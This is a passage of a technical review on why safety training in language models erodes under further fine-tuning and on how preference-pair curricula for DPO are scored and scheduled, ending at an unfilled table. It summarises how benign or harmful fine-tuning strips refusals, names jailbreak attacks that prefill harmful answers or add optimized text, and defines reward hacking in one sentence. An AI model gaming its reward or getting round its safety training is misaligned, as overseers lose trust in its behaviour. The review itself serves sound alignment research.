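Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. They considered a model trained on a very large dataset, representing pretraining, then a much smaller one, representing alignment, and then a third that is smaller still. Under certain assumptions about the data, they proved that as the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the other two worsens at rates inversely related to their sizes. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more under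 the same force.

The proof concerns a model that fits all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. In practice, alignment data come after pretraining data and may have more influence because they are more recent. The theorem therefore can't show how quickly a model forgets one stage during the next. Ji and colleagues also ran experiments.

In the first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy of each after every third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later copies, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when the later copy was trained on the earlier copy's answers. For Llama2-7B, it was 0.159 against 0.202 on the Alpaca instruction data, but only 0.1719 against 0.1721 on TruthfulQA. Ji and colleagues take the lower loss as evidence that models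 return to earlier behavior more easily than they move away from it. But loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it may have been lower because the earlier copies wrote more predictable text.

The second experiment tested behavior. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples of the first kind had better scores at first, but their scores fell faster and dropped below those of the other models before leveling off. The faster fall is unsurprising, because a safer model gives unsafe answers a lower probability and therefore receives a larger gradient from them. This doesn't as easily explain why these models ended up worse than the others. In further experiments, the early decline was faster in larger models and in models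 with more pretraining.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still uses elasticity to explain why fine-tuning weakens safety. If models return to pretraining behavior, teaching a value during pretraining might change what they return to. But Ji and colleagues reversed the behavior by training on opposite examples, so their results don't show that a model returns to its earlier behavior by itself.

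### Rebound and faster relearning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived how supervised fine-tuning changes the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, such as a safe one. They divide the change into a rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers, and a driving force, which depends on the training data. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single token and training on one token doesn't affect others through shared parameters, the two forces are

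$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j b_j^2, \qquad F_{\text{drive}} = \sum_i p_i\,a_i - \sum_j p_j\,b_j$$

Here $S$ is the probability of an aligned answer. Each $a_i$ is the share of one wording among the model's aligned answers, each $b_j$ is the share of one wording among its other answers, and $p$ is the frequency of each answer in the training data. A negative total makes aligned answers less likely.

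The sums of squares are large when the model uses only a few wordings. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and spreads its other answers evenly over ten wordings. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it uses ten wordings for refusals equally often, the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, about eleven times weaker.

A model changes only when it is trained, so the "force" doesn't move it back once training stops. If the training data contain the same answers in the same proportions as the model already gives them, the two forces cancel exactly. The rebound matters when someone then trains the model on different data.

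Huang and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, using versions without chat training where available. After brief instruction training, the models went through up to three stages, most with 8,192 examples. The first stage trained a behavior such as giving safe answers, the second used opposite or unrelated data, and the third returned to the data from the first. The researchers ran each experiment with three random seeds.

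In the second stage the behavior quickly returned to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. This also happened in the other direction, when models that had learned to give harmful advice soon stopped after training on good advice. A simple pull toward harmful pretraining behavior would not explain why both good and bad behavior can be so easy to reverse.

To test the effect of narrow data, the researchers paired the same harmful requests with four sets of safe answers. The narrowest set contained a single refusal sentence, the next contained ten, and the other two contained full answers in one style or in ten. Models trained on narrower sets reached a lower level of safety in the first stage and lost it faster in the second. The loss was faster even among models at the same level of safety, and even when the second stage used only ordinary instructions. Varied examples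 therefore seem to make a behavior last longer, which matters for curricula because sorting pairs by difficulty can put similar examples together.

The third stage resembled relearning in animals. It started from models whose safety rate had returned to within half a percentage point of the original, but those with a longer first stage relearned the behavior faster. The earlier training also left a measurable trace. In one run with Gemma, the original model gave the tokens in the safe answers an average probability (geometric mean) of 25 percent. After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal of the behavior, the average was still 35 percent.

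Some of this trace may reflect the model's memory of style or wording rather than safety, because Huang and colleagues measured it on the same answers that the model had seen in the first stage. Testing relearning with new safe answers from a different author would help to separate the effects of style and safety. The trace does show that a safety score can return to its old value while the model remains different inside. Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and left DPO to future work.

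### Safety lost during harmless training

Training on data unrelated to safety is closer to extinction than training on harmful answers is, because it removes the examples that supported refusal without rewarding the opposite. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why such training can still make a model less safe.

The researchers first observe that safety seems to depend on a few of the billions of directions in which a model's parameters can move. Fine-tuning in a random direction would almost never move the parameters far along these few. The researchers show that fine-tuning can still do so if three conditions hold: safety is very sensitive to a few directions, the first fine-tuning steps almost avoid them, and the loss curves so that later steps turn toward them.

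A steady turn works like acceleration. After a training time $t$, the movement into the sensitive directions grows in proportion to $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of that movement:

$$\text{damage} \;\propto\; (t^2)^2 = t^4$$

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. If fine-tuning moved into the sensitive directions from the beginning, doubling the time would multiply the damage by only 4, though it would start sooner. The result applies only to early training. It could explain why a model seems safe for a while and then suddenly fails.

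The researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Gemini-2.5-Flash rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.2-3B. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's parameters, while LoRA trains a small set of added ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
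| Summaries of dialogues | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 instructions selected by their gradients | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The other model, Qwen3-1.7B, was less stable. Full fine-tuning on the 100 mathematics problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42. The first two LoRA results for Llama show no such damage, though Springer and colleagues call it unavoidable.

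They also measured how far each full fine-tuning run had moved the model in the sensitive directions. This measurement mostly distinguished the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but it failed for the selected instructions and didn't clearly work for LoRA. The experiments support the idea that a few directions matter, but they don't test the fourth-power law, because the researchers found that calculating the necessary curvature would take too much computation.

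The theory also explains only why safe answers become less likely, and it doesn't predict that the model will return to its pretraining behavior. A model could stop refusing a request and start doing something that neither pretraining nor preference training had taught it.

### What drift would look like in a language model

The pigs got worse at carrying coins even though it still earned them food. In the second stage of Huang and colleagues' experiments, and throughout those of Springer and colleagues, the models were no longer trained on the safe answers. Ji and colleagues also changed the data before the behavior reversed. These studies show that models can lose a behavior and relearn it quickly, but they don't demonstrate instinctive drift. Even the comparison with extinction is loose, because a trainer who extinguishes a response only withholds the reward, while these researchers taught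 the models something else.

The result closest to instinctive drift is that Huang and colleagues found a lower level of safety with narrow data in the first stage, when the training still favored safe answers. But those models leveled off early rather than learning the behavior well and then losing it.

In true drift, a model would reach a high reward, and then its reward would steadily fall during further training with the same reward, as its answers became more like those of the pretrained model. Reward hacking is different because the measured reward stays high while the quality of the answers falls. DPO can come closer to drift when the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, but the loss keeps improving, whereas the pigs got less food as they drifted.

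To look for drift, researchers could continue on-policy training long after a model has learned a behavior, such as giving short answers, that conflicts with a strong pretraining habit. They would keep the prompts, the reward function and any KL penalty the same. At regular intervals, they would measure the reward on new prompts and the probability that the original pretrained model gives to the current answers. If the reward fell as this probability rose, and the pattern recurred with other random seeds and a lower learning rate, that would be good evidence of drift.

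Suppose a model learns plain refusals from easy pairs early in a curriculum, then loses them during a later stage that contains only hard pairs, or during later helpfulness training. Researchers could repeat the later stage with some of the easy pairs mixed in. If the refusals survive, the model had lost them because the training signal was missing, and a better schedule can prevent this. If the model still loses them while the easy pairs continue to reward them, the cause could be drift or a conflict with the other pairs. Training on the easy pairs alone for just as long would help distinguish these two causes.

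## How a preference curriculum is built

To build a preference curriculum, a developer scores every preference pair for difficulty and then chooses a schedule for when the model trains on each pair. Two reasonable scoring methods can put the same pair at opposite ends of the order, and some schedules also change how often the model trains on a pair.

### Rating gaps

Many preference datasets already contain the simplest score. Their makers had a judge, often GPT-4, rate each answer, and labelled the higher-rated one as chosen. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, sort pairs by the gap between the two ratings:

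$$M = s_w - s_l$$

A pair counts as easy if the judge rated the chosen answer much higher than the rejected one. The gap between the two ratings takes almost no compute to calculate. In UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset from the company Argilla, about half of the pairs have a gap below 1, so much of the order depends on small differences in ratings.

If a dataset has no ratings, a reward model can supply them, but it must be run on every answer. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) notes that the accuracy of such models roughly follows the logistic function of the gap between the two answers' scores. The model's preference is therefore right about 88 percent of the time when the gap is 2, and about half the time when the gap is near 0.

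This holds only on average, and reward models score individual pairs differently. *Less is More* (2025) found that pairs with a wide gap under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another of similar quality. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe a pair in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one. The language model's own margin favored the correct answer by 5.5. Sorting by the reward model's gap would place this mislabeled pair among the easiest.

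### Ranks within a prompt

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, introduced Curri-DPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, each with four answers rated by GPT-4, and ranked the answers from $R_1$ (best) to $R_4$ (worst). The best answer is always the chosen one, and its opponent gets better from stage to stage:

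- Stage 1 trains on $R_1$ against $R_4$.
- Stage 2 trains on $R_1$ against $R_3$.
- Stage 3 trains on $R_1$ against $R_2$.

After each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model. The difficulty score is the rank gap, which is $j - 1$ for the pair $(R_1, R_j)$, and pairs with a wider gap are easier. This method requires four rated answers per prompt instead of two. Pattnaik and colleagues also tried human ratings from another dataset, and a version that replaces the ratings with the reference model's log-probabilities for the answers. In that version, the order of the three pairs can differ from prompt to prompt.

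As Kumar and colleagues point out, ranks from different prompts aren't comparable. Suppose the four answers to one prompt have ratings of 9, 8.5, 8 and 7.5, and those to another have ratings of 9, 5, 3 and 1. The "easy" pair for the first prompt has a gap of 1.5, while the "hard" pair for the second has a gap of 4. But the method is useful for studying order because every prompt appears in every stage, so the topics stay the same while the difficulty changes. Sorting a whole dataset can put most of the mathematics in one stage and most of the safety prompts in another.

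Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, use rank gaps to train image generators, with pairs from the whole ranking. If there are $M$ images per prompt and $B$ buckets, bucket $k$ holds the pairs whose rank gap $g$ satisfies

$$\frac{(M-1)(B-k)}{B} \;<\; g \;\le\; \frac{(M-1)(B-k+1)}{B}$$

With ten ranked images and three buckets, the easiest bucket contains the 6 pairs whose ranks differ by 7 to 9, the next contains 15 pairs, and the hardest contains 24. The extended version, *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), warns that preferences in close pairs depend on subtle details, so a generator trained on them too early may learn the reward model's biases.

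### Learning time and validation loss

Ratings describe the answers, but a pair's difficulty may also depend on the model that has to learn from it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, therefore measured when a model learns a pair. If $m_t$ is the pair's reward margin after $t$ training steps, its learned step is

$$\text{LS} = \min\{\,t_0 : m_t > 0.4 \ \text{for all}\ t > t_0\,\}$$

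At a margin of 0.4, the model assigns the judge's choice a probability of 60 percent. Gao and colleagues used held-out pairs, because the result for a training pair would depend on when the model had trained on it. They followed 300 held-out pairs through ten runs of each of four models, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order every time, even when the training data differed.

This score is expensive, because someone has to check every held-out pair after every step. The cheaper substitute is the validation loss, the ordinary DPO loss on a pair that the model has not trained on:

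$$\text{VL} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

Gao and colleagues split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and computed the loss on each pair with the model that had not seen it. They did this three times with different splits and averaged the losses. The averaged losses had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the learned step across the four models. The method requires six extra models, which together take as much training as three full runs. Pang and colleagues report an extra 20 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 40 minutes for a full run on UltraFeedback, but this probably leaves out the training of the six models.

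A pair's validation loss measures how poorly a model trained on other pairs predicts which answer is preferred, so unusual pairs count as hard. Suppose 90 percent of the pairs in a dataset favor the longer answer. A pair in which a short, honest answer beats a long, evasive one may have a high loss, even if any person would find the choice obvious. Sorting by validation loss, easiest first, would leave until last the pairs that could stop the model from relying on length.

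### Similarity to the model's own answer

Kumar and colleagues score a pair by what the model does before training. They sample the model's own answer $\hat{y}$ to the prompt and convert all three answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. The score, which they call the preference alignment margin, is

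$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_w}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_l})$$

A high value means the model already answers more like the chosen answer than the rejected one, so the pair is easy. Computing it requires one generated answer per prompt and three runs of a small embedding model.

The score depends on a single random answer, so a model that refuses a request half the time could get a high or a low score. The embedding model also reads only the first 256 tokens and measures general similarity rather than shared values. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with wider rating gaps tended to have answers with *closer* embeddings, and they suspect the embedding model is the cause. For example, a correct and an incorrect answer may differ by a single number.

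### Prompt difficulty as a separate axis

Telling two answers apart can be easy even when the prompt is difficult. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore use two scores in a method called DM-Curri-DPO, also known as 2D-Curri-DPO. For prompt complexity, they sample ten answers from the reference model and have a fixed language model calculate the perplexity of each, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. Complexity is the standard deviation of the ten values:

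$$\text{PC}(x) = \operatorname{SD}\big(\text{PPL}(y^{(1)} \mid x), \dots, \text{PPL}(y^{(10)} \mid x)\big)$$

The other score, pairwise distinguishability, is again the rating gap, $\text{PD} = |S(y_w) - S(y_l)|$. The two scores are barely correlated (0.12 on UltraFeedback and 0.08 on OpenAssistant). The method takes a lot of compute, since UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts require about 640,000 generated answers.

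On 500 prompts, complexity had a rank correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings. But it also reflects how many different answers a prompt allows, so a request for a poem may score as complex even though any chatbot can write one.

Li and colleagues divide each score into three levels, which gives a grid of nine cells, and compare four routes from the easiest cell to the hardest. One route finishes all the simple prompts before moving to more complex ones, and another finishes all the clear preferences first. The other two move diagonally and differ only in how they break ties. A self-paced version (GSP-Curri-DPO) moves next to the cell whose held-out loss fell most during the previous stage. The resulting order was close to a diagonal route.

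The theoretical argument for the second axis is less convincing. The claim is that similar answers make training noisy because each pair's weight swings between values near 0 and 1. But when a pair's margin is near zero, its weight is near 0.5, so similar answers should give fairly steady weights.

### Three kinds of schedule

The simplest schedule is a single sorted pass, in which the trainer turns off shuffling and the model trains on the pairs from easiest to hardest. Each pair appears exactly once, so this schedule is the cleanest test of the effect of order. However, a small change in the scores can move a pair far in the sequence, and neighboring pairs may be very similar.

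The trainer cuts the sorted data into a few buckets and shuffles the pairs within each, which makes the exact scores less important. Curri-DPO drops each bucket once its stage is over, while Croitoru and colleagues add each new bucket to the ones already in use. Li and colleagues mix in some pairs from the previous bucket, equal in number to 20 percent of the current one. Only Croitoru and colleagues' method fits the strict definition of a curriculum by Bengio and colleagues, which requires every easy example to stay in use.

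A growing pool replaces the buckets with a continuous limit. Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, let a model draw at random from the easiest share $c(t)$ of the data after $t$ of $T$ steps. If the pool grew at a constant rate, each new example would have a smaller chance of selection than the ones before it. They therefore made the growth rate inversely proportional to the size of the pool, $dc/dt = P/c$. This means that $c^2$ grows at a constant rate, and if $c$ starts at $c_0$ and reaches 1 at step $T$, the solution is

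$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

With $c_0 = 0.01$, training starts on the easiest 1 percent of the pool. Half of the pool is available after a quarter of the steps, and 71 percent is available after half of the steps.

This schedule changes more than the order. Let $d$ be a pair's position in the sorted data, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair enters the pool after a share of about $d^2$ of the steps, and from then on its chance of selection is inversely proportional to the size of the pool. If the total number of draws equals the number of pairs, the expected number of draws for this pair is about

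$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2(1-d)$$

The easiest pair appears about twice, the middle pair once, and the hardest pair almost never. The easiest half of the data accounts for three quarters of all draws, and the hardest tenth accounts for 1 percent.

Platanios and colleagues reduced this imbalance by continuing to train on the full dataset after step $T$. Staged-Competence, the method Kumar and colleagues propose, doesn't include this extra training. It splits the data into three buckets by preference alignment margin and trains on each in its own stage, drawing from a pool that grows to include the whole bucket only at the stage's last step. It updates the reference model between stages. If pairs are drawn uniformly from the pool, the easiest pair in a bucket appears about ten times over five epochs, and a pair nine tenths of the way through the bucket appears about once. Any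 benefit over shuffled training could therefore come partly from training more on easier pairs.

Most of these schedules also rely on scores fixed before training, so a pair that was hard for the original model may be easy by the time training reaches its bucket. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning for reasoning, treats difficulty as changing with the model.

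### Four pairs in two orders

The table scores four invented pairs by rating gap and by similarity to the model's own answer. The example model has had no safety training, so it helps with harmful requests.

| Pair (chosen answer against rejected answer) | Ratings | Rating gap | Cosine with chosen, rejected | Alignment margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking: a refusal against instructions | 9, 2 | 7 | 0.30, 0.75 | −0.45 |
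| Geometry: a correct proof against a flawed one | 8, 4 | 4 | 0.71, 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Poem: frank feedback against flattery | 7.5, 6 | 1.5 | 0.80, 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Summary: two nearly identical versions | 7.5, 7 | 0.5 | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.01 |

Sorted from easy to hard by rating gap, the four pairs run stalking, geometry, poem, summary. Sorted by alignment margin, they run poem, geometry, summary, stalking. The stalking pair comes first by rating gap because one answer is plainly bad, which makes the pair easy for the judge. It comes last by alignment margin because the model would write the bad answer itself, which makes the pair hard for the model.

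The two scores resemble two different procedures in animal training. In Lawrence's experiments, animals started with stimuli that were easy to tell apart, as a model does in a curriculum ordered by rating gap. Skinner's dog started with movements it already made, which is closer to a curriculum ordered by alignment margin. Evidence for one procedure doesn't automatically support the other, and the same is true of language model experiments that use different scores.

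### What "hard" mixes together

Pairs can end up at the hard end of a curriculum for quite different reasons:

- The answers may differ in a subtle value, such as how much frankness a kind reply should contain.
- They may be nearly identical, so there is little to learn. Pang and colleagues suggest that such pairs can make both answers less likely.
- The label may be wrong.
- The task may be beyond the model, which then can't recognize why the chosen answer is better.

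A developer would want to keep subtle pairs, drop nearly identical ones, correct wrong labels, and save tasks the model can't handle for a larger one. A single difficulty score doesn't separate these cases.

Gao and colleagues tested whether pairs with a high validation loss are mostly mislabeled or mostly too hard for the model. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent, and the model did no better. This suggests that most of the labels were right, but a sizable minority could still have been wrong, because reversing them all would help only if more than about half were wrong. They also trained models of three sizes on the sorted data. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, did best when trained on the easiest 64 percent, and the largest, with 14 billion, did best when trained on the easiest 81 percent. This fits the idea that some pairs were too hard for the smaller model.

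Many of these hard pairs involve mathematics. When Gao and colleagues left out the hardest half of UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B scored 14.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 30.4 percent after ordinary DPO. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but validation loss still seems to largely reflect skill, so it is a doubtful way to order pairs meant to teach values.

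### An audit of safety labels

Labels can also mislead without being mistakes. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify every answer in two popular datasets as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2 percent of the chosen answers were unsafe. In the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, 87.2 percent of the *rejected* answers were safe. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the chosen answer agrees to help while the rejected one declines.

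Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840. The following breakdown follows from the published percentages and the share of pairs that passed this filter.

| Chosen answer, rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe, safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
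| Unsafe, safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Pairs that favor an unsafe answer over a safe one are rare in both PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, although Kumar and colleagues describe the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted. Most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF compare two unsafe answers, and most in HH-RLHF compare two safe ones. Even if the labels are accurate as comparisons, a model may learn little from them about when to refuse. The judge's errors are too small to change these results much, since it agreed with human annotators on 93 percent of a sample of 200 answers.

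If both answers in a pair are unsafe, but one gives detailed instructions and the other gives vague ones, the rating gap may still be wide. Sorting by that gap will then place the pair early in the curriculum as an easy example of safety. The developer therefore has to check what the labels mean before deciding on an order.

### Easy examples of a value

For a skill, a natural definition of an easy task is one at which the model often succeeds, so more tasks become easy as models improve. For a value, the model may be able to write either answer but tend toward the wrong one. The stalking pair, for example, takes almost no skill, since a refusal is short and simple. More capable models also won't make people agree on how frank to be about a friend's poem.

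An easy example of a value is better defined as a clear case, one in which:

- independent judges nearly all prefer the same answer;
- the answers differ in the value and in little else, such as length or tone;
- the model is able to write both answers.

None of the scores described here tests all three conditions. The rating gap comes closest to testing the first, but a wide gap from one judge doesn't show that many judges would agree. *Less is More* partly addresses this by giving a pair low priority if any of several reward sources assigns it a small margin. The second condition matters because if easy pairs also differ in style, the model could learn the style instead. A developer could check the third by sampling several answers from the model, and could record the model's current tendency as a separate score.

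Disagreement among judges is also worth keeping in the data. If the dataset records how the judges' votes split instead of a single label, DPO won't keep raising the margin on a question that divides them, such as how frank to be about the poem.

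## Staged training with a moving reference model

Some preference curricula order the pairs and also reset the reference model to the current model after each stage. Staged-Competence, one such method from Kumar and colleagues, made three open models considerably safer than ordinary DPO did, both on unfamiliar prompts and under attack. But resetting the reference also lets a model move further from its starting point, which might make it safer regardless of the order of the pairs.

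### Curri-DPO in 2024

Pattnaik and colleagues had already combined an easy-to-hard order with resets in Curri-DPO. For each prompt with four answers, the method trains first on the best answer paired with the worst, and last on the best paired with the second best. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with those Zephyr gave before preference training. The table shows the win rates on three sets of prompts, and the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

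| Training | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest-gap pairs only | 7.08 | 93.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| All three pairs, shuffled | 6.91 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| All three, sorted, in one run | 7.04 | 74.6% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Three stages, fixed reference | 6.94 | 85.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Three stages, reference reset | 7.43 | 90.7% | 87.1% | 87.9% |

Sorting the pairs in a single run gave lower win rates than shuffling them. The reset improved all four results, and it raised the WizardLM win rate of a second model, Mistral-7B, from 68.0 to 81.8 percent. But when the researchers ranked the pairs by the reference model's probabilities, resetting lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score from 7.36 to 7.01, although the win rates rose.

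The sorted single run and the three stages with a fixed reference use the same order and the same reference, yet their win rates differ by 6 to 10 points. Perhaps each new stage restarted the learning-rate schedule, so the model took larger steps on the hard pairs than it did in the single run. If so, even this comparison changes the learning rate as well as the division into stages.

Pattnaik and colleagues also ran the stages in reverse on a third model, Tulu-13B. Its win rate was 70.6 percent on WizardLM and 66.1 percent on UltraFeedback, compared with 76.1 and 69.4 percent when the easy pairs came first. This is fairly direct evidence that order matters, but it comes from one model. The difference may be due to which pairs came last rather than to starting with easy ones.

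On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, Curri-DPO had a win rate of 69.0 percent, compared with 59.4 percent for DPO trained on the widest-gap pairs. In one published example, the Curri-DPO model warned that the requested song lyrics were dangerous and then wrote them. A judge can reasonably prefer this to an answer without a warning, so the win rate doesn't show how often the model refused.

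### The Staged-Competence algorithm

Staged-Competence uses resets like Curri-DPO, but it also controls the order within each stage. It works as follows:

1. Sort all the pairs by how much closer the model's own answer is to the chosen answer than to the rejected one, and cut the sorted list into three equal buckets.
2. Make the original model the reference, and train a copy of it on the easiest bucket with DPO.
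3. Within the stage, draw pairs at random from a pool that starts with the easiest 1 percent of the bucket and grows until it contains the whole bucket.
4. Freeze the trained model as the new reference, and repeat the process with the next bucket.

Kumar and colleagues had about 7,400 training pairs for each model, so each bucket held roughly 2,460. With 32 pairs per step and five epochs, a stage lasted about 385 steps. The first pool had only about 25 pairs, too few to fill one step. Half of the bucket became available after roughly 96 steps. The three stages together took about as many steps as five epochs of ordinary DPO on the full dataset.

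Each reset returns every pair's margin to zero and its weight to 0.5, even if the model already ranks the pair correctly.

The researchers tried one, three, five and seven stages on a separate validation set and chose three because it gave the most stable results across the models. Changing the number of stages changes both the number of resets and how finely the pairs are sorted.

### Results on unfamiliar prompts and under attack

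The experiments used versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the safety training. Before preference training, these models gave harmful answers to 73 to 94 percent of the requests in the three test collections. Kumar and colleagues trained each model with five methods and three random seeds per method. They kept β at 0.1 and used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

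The rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar requests, averaged over the models and seeds, was 23.5 percent after ordinary DPO and 9.9 percent after Staged-Competence. The average success rate of five attacks fell from 37.4 to 20.9 percent. Some of these attacks supplied the opening of a harmful answer, while others added optimized text to the request or had another model reword it.

The table compares the two methods on each model, with ordinary DPO first. Pair accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

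| Model | Attack success | Pair accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.6% → 22.7% | 88.9% → 90.0% | 59.9% → 57.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% → 31.2% | 86.1% → 88.8% | 71.0% → 70.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 30.8% → 8.8% | 83.6% → 85.3% | 62.9% → 59.9% |

Pair accuracy improved by less than 3 points, so a developer who measured only that would have missed most of the difference in safety. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Staged-Competence models wrongly refused at most 1.1 percent on average, so they didn't become safer simply by refusing everything.

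The improvement is less certain for some attacks than for others. Three of the attacks used only 40 harmful requests each, while the other two used about 400. When another model reworded the requests, the two methods' results on Llama were within one standard deviation of each other. The automated judge probably does not exaggerate the improvement. Of its 14 disagreements with the human annotators, 13 were harmful answers that it had labeled safe, so it undercounts harm, and ordinary DPO leaves more harmful answers for it to miss.

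The improvement extended to kinds of harm that were rare in training. For kinds that each made up less than 5 percent of the training prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7 to 7.5 percent. For the more common kinds, it fell from 16.5 to 4.4 percent, also a reduction of about three quarters. The two final rates are too low to match the three-seed average of 9.9 percent, and they agree much better with the single runs in the paper's first version.

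### Model size, amount of data and depth

Staged-Competence had a larger advantage over ordinary DPO in bigger models. Its rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar requests was lower by 1.5 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 13 for Qwen3-4B and 29 for Qwen3-8B. The rate after Staged-Competence stayed between 2 and 8 percent, while the rate after ordinary DPO rose with model size. However, one developer had removed the safety training from the two smaller models and another had removed it from the largest, so the largest may have been harder to retrain for reasons other than its size.

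Kumar and colleagues also trained on part of the data, taking the same share of each bucket. The table gives the rate of harmful answers, averaged over the three test collections. Each result comes from a single run. The last column uses pairs from BeaverTails, a larger public dataset that provided 36,293 training pairs.

| Method and share of data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B on BeaverTails |
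|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, 100% | 23.6% | 32.9% | 58.5% |
| Staged-Competence, 50% | 12.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
| Staged-Competence, 75% | 10.3% | 16.1% | 20.8% |
| Staged-Competence, 100% | 11.4% | 4.0% | 23.2% |

Staged-Competence with three quarters of the data was safer than ordinary DPO with all of it. Half of the data was enough for Llama, but for Qwen it was enough only on BeaverTails. The researchers didn't run ordinary DPO on the smaller shares, so the table doesn't show how much of the data ordinary DPO needs.

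On BeaverTails, Llama improved by only 6.6 points and still gave harmful answers 65.6 percent of the time. Pair accuracy was about 63 percent, compared with about 89 percent on the original dataset. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier, and a staged order evidently can't make up for weak training data.

They also repeated the experiment on the original models, with their safety training intact. These models rarely gave harmful answers even after ordinary DPO, so there was little left to improve. The largest change was for Llama on one collection, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 6.7 to 3.8 percent.

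To find out how deep into an answer the training reached, the researchers took 200 harmful answers and compared the probability of each token before and after training. At position $t$, they calculated

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at that position and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. A positive value means that training made the harmful continuation less likely. Staged-Competence had higher values than ordinary DPO at nearly all of the 128 positions tested, and its total was about three times as large. This may explain why it resists attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer, since the model is still less likely to continue such an answer once it has begun. But a model that had simply moved about three times as far from its original behavior would probably show much the same pattern.

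### Separating the gains from sorting and from resets

Three of the five methods lie between ordinary DPO and Staged-Competence. The first sorts the pairs from easy to hard in a single stage and keeps the original reference model. The second draws from a growing pool of pairs and also keeps the original reference. The third follows Curri-DPO: it uses three buckets and resets the reference model, but orders the pairs randomly within each bucket.

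The paper's first version, from May 2026, gives results for one run of each method. For each model, the first number in the table is the average rate of harmful answers on the three test collections, and the second is the average success rate of two attacks.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
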